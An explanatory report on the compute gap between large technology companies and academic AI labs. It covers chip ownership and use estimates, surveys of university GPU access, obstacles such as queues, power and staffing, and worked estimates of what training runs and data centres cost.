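# Unequal access to AI compute between large technology companies and academic labs, and whether custom AI chips can narrow it

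## What AI compute is and who owns it

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and most of those chips belong to a handful of American technology companies. University researchers study the same kinds of system, but a typical academic can use a few chips at a time, while a leading AI company can draw on the equivalent of more than a million. This difference is usually called the compute divide.

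Nvidia, an American chip designer, supplies most of the world's AI computing capacity. Google, Amazon and a few other companies now also design AI chips, which they run in their own data centres and sometimes rent out. These chips could add to the supply and benefit researchers, depending on what they cost to design, who gets them first and whether research software will run on them.

### The chips and their arithmetic

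The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many FLOP it can perform per second.

Neural networks repeat a few operations on enormous quantities of numbers, a task poorly suited to ordinary processors. A GPU (graphics processing unit), originally developed for drawing images, does many calculations in parallel, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have become the standard hardware for AI research. Any chip that speeds up AI calculations is called an accelerator. A custom AI chip is an accelerator that a company has designed for its own AI work. The main examples are Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium. The five biggest designers had delivered some 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you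 need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware. About half of those chips were Nvidia's, and they supplied over 66% of the computing capacity.

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the number of operations per second. AI developers have learned to use less precise numbers, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Comparisons between chips therefore have to use the same precision for each chip. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at 8 bits, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its reference figure.

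Compute is used for training and inference. Training fits a model to data by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes weeks or months of concentrated effort, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

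Training on this scale needs many chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 160 years at its 8-bit peak speed. Ten thousand H100s would take about six days at peak speed, or about two weeks at 40% of it. The percentage of peak speed achieved is called utilisation, and it is always well below 100% in large runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 large systems, reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. The growth came mainly from bigger machines, and the biggest now contain more than 100,000 chips.

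The chips also have to exchange data quickly. In a common arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own slice of the data, and then all the chips combine their results before any of them can start the next step. A model too large for one chip's memory needs even more traffic, because the chips that hold its parts must pass intermediate results to one another within every step. On a slow network, the chips spend much of their time waiting. A thousand GPUs with fast links in one building can therefore train models much faster than a thousand GPUs scattered across two hundred university departments, even though the two groups have nominally equal compute.

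### Counting different chips in one unit

A count such as twenty million chips is not very informative, because one chip may be several times as fast as another. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Owners*, therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The database gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed.

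Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second, so each chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The world had about 20 million AI chips at the end of 2025, whether counted individually or in H100 equivalents, because older and slower chips roughly offset the newer ones.

The conversion uses only the arithmetic speed on the specification sheet. Chips also differ in memory capacity, memory speed and software stability, so, as Epoch AI acknowledges, the same number of H100-equivalents may do more or less useful work depending on the chip. The unit is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is typically the limit. In inference, moving data in and out of memory often matters more. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed a separate index that includes memory and the links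 between chips. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to the findings for November 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

A university group whose programs run only on Nvidia GPUs cannot use TPUs, however many H100-equivalents they provide, until someone adapts the programs. This is another reason H100-equivalents are a poor guide for a researcher choosing between two similar offers of computing time, though they are good enough for comparing holdings that differ by factors of a thousand.

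### Who owns the chips

The largest owners of data centres, called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in most lists, Oracle. At the end of 2025 these five together held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google was the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in TPUs, or about a quarter of the world total.

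Companies rarely publish counts of their chips, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI uses chip designers' reported revenue and estimated average prices to work out how many chips were sold, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half splits. Epoch combines the two and checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed flat in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's investment in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch judged this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

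Among custom chips, Epoch credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. This is largely why the hyperscalers' share of all compute is well above their share of Nvidia's 2025 sales, which Epoch puts at somewhat over 55%.

The estimates have wide margins of error, and some of the choices behind them bias them in known directions. The tracked total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, but leaves out the smaller custom-chip programmes of Meta and Microsoft. It counts chips from roughly when the designer books the sale, which can be weeks or months before they run in a data centre. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) also corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The broad finding still holds, because correcting the 71% by a few percentage points would leave five companies with roughly two-thirds of the tracked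 compute or more.

Epoch's database has no separate category for universities. It lists the hyperscalers, some large cloud companies, one AI developer and, as a single group, Chinese buyers. All other owners, including American and European universities, fall under "Other", which is not fully broken down.

At the end of November 2026, the ownership data still stopped at the fourth quarter of 2025, and the totals have certainly changed since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 alone, equal to about 40% of all the computing power Google held at the end of 2025. Some of those chips may not have gone to Google, because Broadcom planned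 to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic, so the simple rule for assigning TPUs to owners may no longer hold.

### Who uses them

Ownership figures are a misleading guide to who can run experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, have owned very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch's ownership figures list all of that compute under the companies that rent it out.

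The owners use their chips for three broad purposes. They rent them to customers through their cloud businesses (except Meta, which had no cloud division when Epoch compiled the data), supply their own AI laboratories, and run products. For instance, the systems that choose which posts and advertisements appear on Instagram are now large neural networks that use a great deal of compute. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with search, advertising and other uses, although some of the cloud half also serves DeepMind's models to business customers.

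In September 2026 Epoch published a second database, the AI Chip Users explorer, which estimates what five American developers actually had at their disposal for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
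|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company, SpaceX |

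The OpenAI estimate is the best supported, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of GPUs Nvidia was then selling. The mix matters because, on Epoch's specifications, a megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100-equivalents and a megawatt of the newer GB200s about 1,200. As a check, Epoch made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the going price of a GPU-hour. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

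The other estimates are based on weaker evidence. For Anthropic, Epoch relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the mismatch. For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, it is hard to know how the parent company divides its chips, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes these two estimates as especially uncertain.

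The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The five developers' share of the world's compute depends on how long chips take to install. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold chips worth roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes a quarter of a year, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used a little under 40% of them. If it takes half a year, only about 12 million were running, and the five used about half. Epoch concluded in May 2026 that the leading laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Its later figures support that conclusion under the shorter delay but leave it borderline under the longer one. The rest of the compute goes to smaller developers, to recommendation systems, to models for images, biology or robotics, and to running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

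The laboratories' share has probably risen since. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the total and kept growing at such rates, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration and doubts that anyone could keep paying for such growth, but spending so far is in line with it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

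Who uses compute can also change much faster than who owns it. xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, for its own models. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it.

Two companies that own almost no chips have become leading AI developers by renting computing time, so a university does not need to own a data centre to do large-scale work. It does need to pay for that time, in a market where those two companies are also customers.

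### Absolute and relative gaps

The term "compute divide" can refer to an absolute or a relative gap. A researcher faces an absolute gap when an experiment needs more chips, more memory, faster links between chips or more computing time than the researcher has, so the gap may exist for one study but not another. The relative gap is how many times more compute a leading firm has than the researcher.

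A research group can gain compute and still fall further behind large technology companies. Suppose a group had eight H100s at the end of 2023, when OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents, a ratio of roughly 13,000 to one. If the group had eighty H100s by the end of 2025, it could run many experiments that were previously out of reach. But OpenAI had grown to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by then, so the ratio would have widened to about 22,000 to one.

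Better chips have a similar effect. The H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016. A researcher with a fixed grant gets the full benefit, but so does every company that buys the same chips. Falling prices therefore do little to change the ratio of company to academic compute.

How much the compute gap between large companies and academic labs matters depends on the research. A researcher who wants to repeat a published experiment or study the inner workings of an open-weight model needs a fixed amount of compute, and is no worse off if Google has more. But a group trying to find out what the next generation of models can do before the companies do needs more compute as the companies spend more.

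The relative gap also depends on what is counted as the company's compute. Google's entire holding at the end of 2025 was about 625,000 times that of a group with eight H100s. The compute OpenAI used was about 218,000 times the group's, but only around half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest went to serving its users. Counting only the research and training half, which most closely matches what a university does with its chips, lowers the ratio to about 109,000 to one.

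## What academic researchers have to work with

A group with eight H100s, the example in the ratios above, would be better equipped than most academic groups. Universities publish little about their hardware, so the evidence comes from a few surveys and what researchers report in their papers. Most of it points to one to eight GPUs per project.

### Surveys of academic hardware

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a single experiment or project. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre GPUs. The most common models were the A100, the H100's predecessor,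 and two cheaper cards, the RTX 3090 and the A6000. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for renting cloud computing time.

The sample is small. The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so people frustrated with their hardware may have been more likely to respond. The cloud figure may be especially unreliable because the survey asked respondents for their own monthly budget, and a PhD student may not know what a supervisor's grants could pay for.

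The figure of four GPUs looks more reliable because later studies using other methods found much the same number. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Most respondents were academics, and most projects had used between one and eight GPUs. Among accepted papers at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. These figures count the GPUs used rather than those available, so they may include researchers who had sixteen but needed only four, and may miss projects that were dropped because the researcher had only two.

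The most recent evidence comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which extracted the hardware reported in 13,921 papers from three conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two GPUs, just over half used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. The chips also improved greatly. The peak speed of the median paper's largest setup rose from 91 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which matches four A100s.

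That is almost a fourteenfold gain in five years. But the compute used for the most notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or more than a thousandfold over the same period.

Only 39% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, and the published counts are probably too low. When Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% said fewer. Researchers who query a company's model over the internet usually report no hardware.

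After adjusting for year, venue and topic, Chen and colleagues found that papers with industry authors reported about 85% more GPU capacity than other papers. This gap is far smaller than the one in the ownership figures, probably because companies seldom describe their largest runs at academic conferences. Custom chips rarely appear in the papers. The study found TPUs in 167 of them, or about 1%.

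### Training a model on four GPUs

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a large general dataset. Few academics attempt it. In the 2024 survey, 70–80% of respondents used GPUs for running models, training small ones or fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model with a little extra training). Only 17% had run pre-training experiments with models of under a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues thought this was partly because academics didn't know how long a run would take, so they measured run times.

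They took published models with known training recipes and loaded each one onto one to eight GPUs of four types. They estimated the full training time by timing a few steps and multiplying by the number of steps in the original recipe. For each combination of model and GPUs, they searched for the fastest settings. Some settings speed up the arithmetic with no drawback for the user, such as compiling the model into code tuned for the GPU. Others save memory, because a large model often needs more than a small machine has. The program can discard intermediate results and recompute them later, split the model's data across the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each, or move some of it into the computer's ordinary memory. These methods add work that takes time, but the freed memory lets each GPU process more data at once, and with several GPUs this often more than made up for the lost time.

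The main example was Pythia-1B, an open-weight language model with one billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings. The table gives the best times for four sizes of Pythia, with approximate machine costs at September 2024 prices.

| Model size (parameters) | Four RTX 3090s ($13,000) | Four A100s ($85,000) | Eight H100s ($250,000) |
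|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

The 18-day figure is probably optimistic. By the paper's numbers, the run needs 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take four A100s just under 18 days at full peak speed. The estimate therefore leaves almost no room for the efficiency losses that occur in real runs. The default time of 41 days implies a utilisation of about 43%, and a cautious group would plan for something between the two. Khandelwal and colleagues also did not train any of the models to completion, and their times cover a single successful run, excluding failed attempts and tests of different training settings.

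The recipes are also modest by later standards. OLMo-1B, a 2024 model about the size of Pythia-1B, was trained on ten times as much text, so the same four A100s would need roughly six months to train it. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 5,000 times as much compute as Pythia-1B's. So a group with four good GPUs can do controlled experiments on models of around a billion parameters, which many academics had assumed was impossible, but this brings it no closer to training a frontier model.

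### Differences between universities

Some researchers have much less computing power than four good GPUs would provide, while others have access to thousands of GPUs. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A Swiss respondent was expecting a system of 10,000 GPUs for all the country's universities. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) describes eight institutions that still use V100s, an Nvidia model from 2017, alongside newer chips. The University of Texas planned to reserve more than 1,000 advanced GPUs for its own centre for generative AI, according to UT Austin's *UT eclipses 5000 GPUs to increase dominance in open source AI* (2025).

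Research money is just as uneven. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of North American computing departments, tracks 57 US departments that have reported their externally funded research spending every year since 2020. Between 2024 and 2025, the 90th percentile of that spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million. The median rose from $8.6 million to $10.0 million, while the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed almost flat, between $2 million and $5 million.

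With 57 departments, the 90th percentile depends on about six at the top, so one or two very large awards could change it substantially. In the full 2025 sample of 93 departments, the 90th percentile was lower, at $36.8 million. The figures cover all external research spending, including salaries, so they show which departments could afford hardware but not which ones bought it.

The differences between types of university are easier to trust. Departments at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class in the standard US classification, had a median of $11.4 million in 2025. Departments at R2 universities, the next class down, had a median of $3.4 million, although only 11 of them responded. The median was $3.25 million for departments with up to 25 tenure-track staff and $25.4 million for those with more than 75. Headcount explains part of that gap, but a cluster costs the same whether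 20 or 80 professors share it.

Spending on computing research also varies by location, even among R1 universities. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, compared 146 of them using federal data for the 2024 fiscal year. Universities in states that qualify for EPSCoR spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research, while the others spent a median of $14.9 million. EPSCoR is a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme for states that have won relatively little federal research money.

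Allen and Taufer suspect that such differences reinforce themselves. A university with staff to help write proposals and its own money and facilities to commit wins more grants, which pay for infrastructure that helps it win the next ones. Grants have also become harder to win. In the 2025 fiscal year, the NSF made about 20% fewer new grants from a steady budget, and the success rate fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer offer the cycle as something for the field to investigate. The spending figures are consistent with it but cannot establish it on their own.

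### Harvard's cluster

The Kempner Institute at Harvard, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world. The institute opened in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Priscilla Chan. The cluster was expanded in 2026, and the institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* now lists 1,144 Nvidia GPUs: 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 144 A100s and 192 RTX PRO 6000s.

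Harvard may now buy a second cluster of about the same size, open to the whole university. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $25 million, though this is not final. That is about $23,000 for each of 1,100 GPUs. An H100 alone cost about $30,000 in September 2024, so the plan must depend on lower prices or include some cheaper chips, and it is unclear how much of the networking and other equipment the sum covers. $25 million is more than twice what the median R1 department spends on externally funded research in a year, and about four years of computing research spending at the median R1 university in an EPSCoR state.

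An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so the 808 H200s and H100s count as 808 H100-equivalents. The other chips count as less than one each, which puts the whole cluster between 808 and 1,144. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 4,400 to 6,200 times as many as the cluster. Google DeepMind is a fairer comparison because it is a research laboratory, and it could use about 1,400 to 2,000 times as many as the cluster. Most of Google's chips are TPUs, so these ratios compare arithmetic speed, not how useful the chips would be to a Harvard researcher.

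The second cluster would halve these ratios only if Google stopped buying chips. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly one Kempner cluster's worth of TPUs an hour.

### Obstacles that money for chips does not remove

Few Harvard researchers can use the whole cluster. The Kempner's standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. Bernardo Sabatini, the institute's co-director, told The Harvard Crimson that demand for GPUs at the university was "essentially infinite".

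Other clusters ration their chips mainly by making people wait. One respondent in the 2024 survey reported waiting up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. Large jobs are the hardest to schedule because a training run needs all its GPUs at once, so the smaller jobs on them have to finish first. In *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026), the Kempner's executive director, Elise Porter, says that at most universities one such project would hold up everyone else's work for months. The Kempner's expanded cluster can give one project nearly 400 H200s while smaller jobs carry on elsewhere. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would still occupy those H200s for about a year in 8-bit arithmetic, or about two years in 16-bit. National supercomputers are also under strain, and Times Higher Education's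 *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that academics are turning to the private sector.

A university may also own many GPUs that cannot all work on the same job. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster did not support jobs spanning more than one machine. However many servers their university buys, each of their experiments must fit on one, which usually has at most eight GPUs.

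The chips also need electricity and cooling. At Epoch AI's figure of about 690 H100s per megawatt, an eight-GPU server draws around 12 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary office circuit can supply. The Kempner's H100s and H200s alone would need more than a megawatt. Harvard houses them off campus, in a data centre in Holyoke, in western Massachusetts, that it shares with other Boston-area universities. A university without such partners has to build or rent space before it can run its chips.

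Renting computing time avoids the building work but fits badly with the way grants pay. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at under $200,000 and a five-year reservation of a similar one from Amazon at about $650,000. At those prices, buying becomes cheaper after about a year and a half, or somewhat later with the university's power and staff costs included. A group with a short grant may not be able to count on funding for that long. The Kempner's gift, by contrast, pays out over 15 years.

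Cloud bills are also hard to predict, as are bills for commercial models, which companies charge for by the token (a small unit of text). A grant, however, provides a fixed sum that the researcher has to justify in advance. Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education*, held discussions with 202 people involved in teaching AI at American institutions. Participants described students who were afraid of accidentally spending $10,000, and a class project that used up all the course's tokens in one weekend. A research group that runs thousands of queries through a commercial model takes the same risk with its grant. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls public cloud services "prohibitively expensive" for leading-edge research and proposes that grants include an allocation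 of equipment or computing time. Researchers would then know in advance how much computing their grant provides.

Even applying for funding takes resources that smaller universities lack. Allen and Taufer cite a $293 million AI programme that the US Department of Energy opened in March 2026, with a first deadline about six weeks later. That is enough time for a university with an established team and a grants office to write a proposal, but probably not for a professor with a heavy teaching load and no such office. Some programmes also require the university to commit its own money, facilities or staff before it knows whether it will win.

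Finally, academic labs need staff to run the machines. Participants in discussions that Cowit and colleagues organised said that industry often "poached" skilled technical staff, leaving some departments dependent on one person, or on a professor who did the work unpaid. The Kempner has its own team of research engineers, and the $150 million of its gift reportedly set aside for computing includes 15 years of engineers' salaries. A department that wins a one-off equipment grant gets GPUs but no engineers, and to hire them it has to compete with the companies that already own most of the chips.

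## What a large training run and its data centre cost

Four numbers are enough for a good first estimate of what a training run costs: the size of the model, the amount of text, the speed of the chips and the hourly price of a chip. The estimate is a few hundred dollars for a small research model and millions for a large one. Companies that train large models also pay for preliminary experiments and for data centres that cost billions.

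### From model size to GPU-hours

A language model reads its training text as tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP, so the total is:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

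Pythia-1B, the model that Khandelwal and colleagues timed, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the 1.9 × 10^21 in their paper. It leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra arithmetic for very long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule counts only the parameters in use.

The next step is to divide by the speed the chips actually reach:

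*GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)*

An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 990 trillion FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes 40% utilisation for large runs, which gives about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take one H100 about 83 hours. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.4 million GPU-hours.

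The last step is the price, for which EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures from mid-October 2026. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The median advertised price among 34 providers was $3.53. Together they give a reasonable range, but the gap between them doesn't measure the discount a customer can negotiate, because they come from different data.

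| Training run | Total FLOP | H100-hours | Rent | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 83 | $230–290 | 21 hours |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $12–15 million | 125 years |
| Any run of 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $19–25 million | 198 years |

The 70-billion-parameter run costs 52,500 times as much as the small one because the model is 70 times as large and is trained on 750 times as much text. A developer who makes both the model and the training text ten times as large pays a hundred times as much. Utilisation affects the cost as much as price does. At 20% utilisation instead of 40%, every bill in the table would double.

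The figure of 125 years covers only the time spent on arithmetic. Standard training methods keep around 16 bytes of working data for each parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, while four H100s have a total of 0.32 terabytes of memory. The group would have to keep most of the data outside the GPUs' memory, which would make the run take even longer.

### What the rental price leaves out

The hourly price covers the chip, its server, the network, electricity, cooling and the owner's profit. Electricity is a small part of that price. At 690 H100s per megawatt, each chip and its share of the other equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running each chip costs 12 cents an hour in electricity, or about 4% of the lower rental price.

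The price excludes staff, and the GPU-hours in the table cover only one successful run. A developer first has to choose the model's design, text mixture and training settings, usually by training smaller models. Training a model a tenth of the size on a tenth of the text costs 1% of the final run, or $120,000–150,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a hundred such tests cost as much as the run itself. Hardware faults and failed runs add to the total.

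The standard historical estimate of the full cost comes from a 2024 paper by Ben Cottier and colleagues, which found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year, or tenfold in a little over two and a half years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year, and gives two reasons for the difference. Training runs had been getting longer, so each one used up more of a machine's life, and staff made up a substantial and rising share of training costs.

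A more recent analysis by Epoch AI uses company accounts to break down spending on compute and staff at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
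| Staff and everything else | 2,900 (30%) | 134 (43%) | 120 (38%) |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The figures for the Chinese companies come from their share-listing documents. Those for Anthropic come from press reports of its internal projections, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. All three companies spent more on research and training than on inference. Anthropic's $4.1 billion would have rented enough H100s for about 340 of the 70-billion-parameter runs above, at $12 million each, so a university that could afford one run would still be far from able to copy Anthropic's research programme.

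Spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the whole first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

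These sums pay for answering users' questions as well as for training, so they overstate what it costs to develop a model. Anthropic's latest quarter was also unusual because about $5 billion of the spending went to short-term compute, which cost considerably more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026).

### What a data centre adds

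Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. Huang sells the most expensive part of it, but the financing for Anthropic's projects suggests a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors are committing $34.5 billion for TPU systems that draw just over a gigawatt. Other lenders are providing $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computers, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, these come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, about three-quarters of it for the computers. The buildings probably cost more than this, because the loans may not cover their full cost.

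*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of data centres in different countries and finds that cheap land and labour save a developer little, because computers cost about the same everywhere. Time matters far more. In the model, opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, or more than 5% of its total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less than the delay. Losing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on GPU servers about a third as much. The site is illustrative, but the results help explain why companies pay so much for places where they can start soon.

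Before an empty field can house a data centre, it needs a large power connection, with substations and sometimes new transmission lines, as well as permits and a builder with the right equipment. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* puts the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 24 to 36 months. Projects can also fall behind schedule. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was due to be finished in March 2026 with 1.2 gigawatts of power. By July, according to the magazine Palladium (2026), it was likely to reach full power as late as mid-2027, and the developers had dropped an expansion of nearly another gigawatt.

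Cooling adds relatively little to a data centre's running costs, even though almost all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat that fans, pumps and chillers have to remove. In the industry-wide data that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses, a data centre's total power is only slightly higher than the power its computers draw. The owner still has to install all the cooling equipment before switching on the first chip.

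### Borrowing against future use

Few AI developers could pay these costs upfront. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders made up the difference, according to Epoch AI.

To finance the TPUs, the investors lend to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys the racks as they become available and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Broadcom, which profits from every Google-designed TPU it supplies, backs $30 billion of the loan. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers the remaining losses on that $30 billion, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

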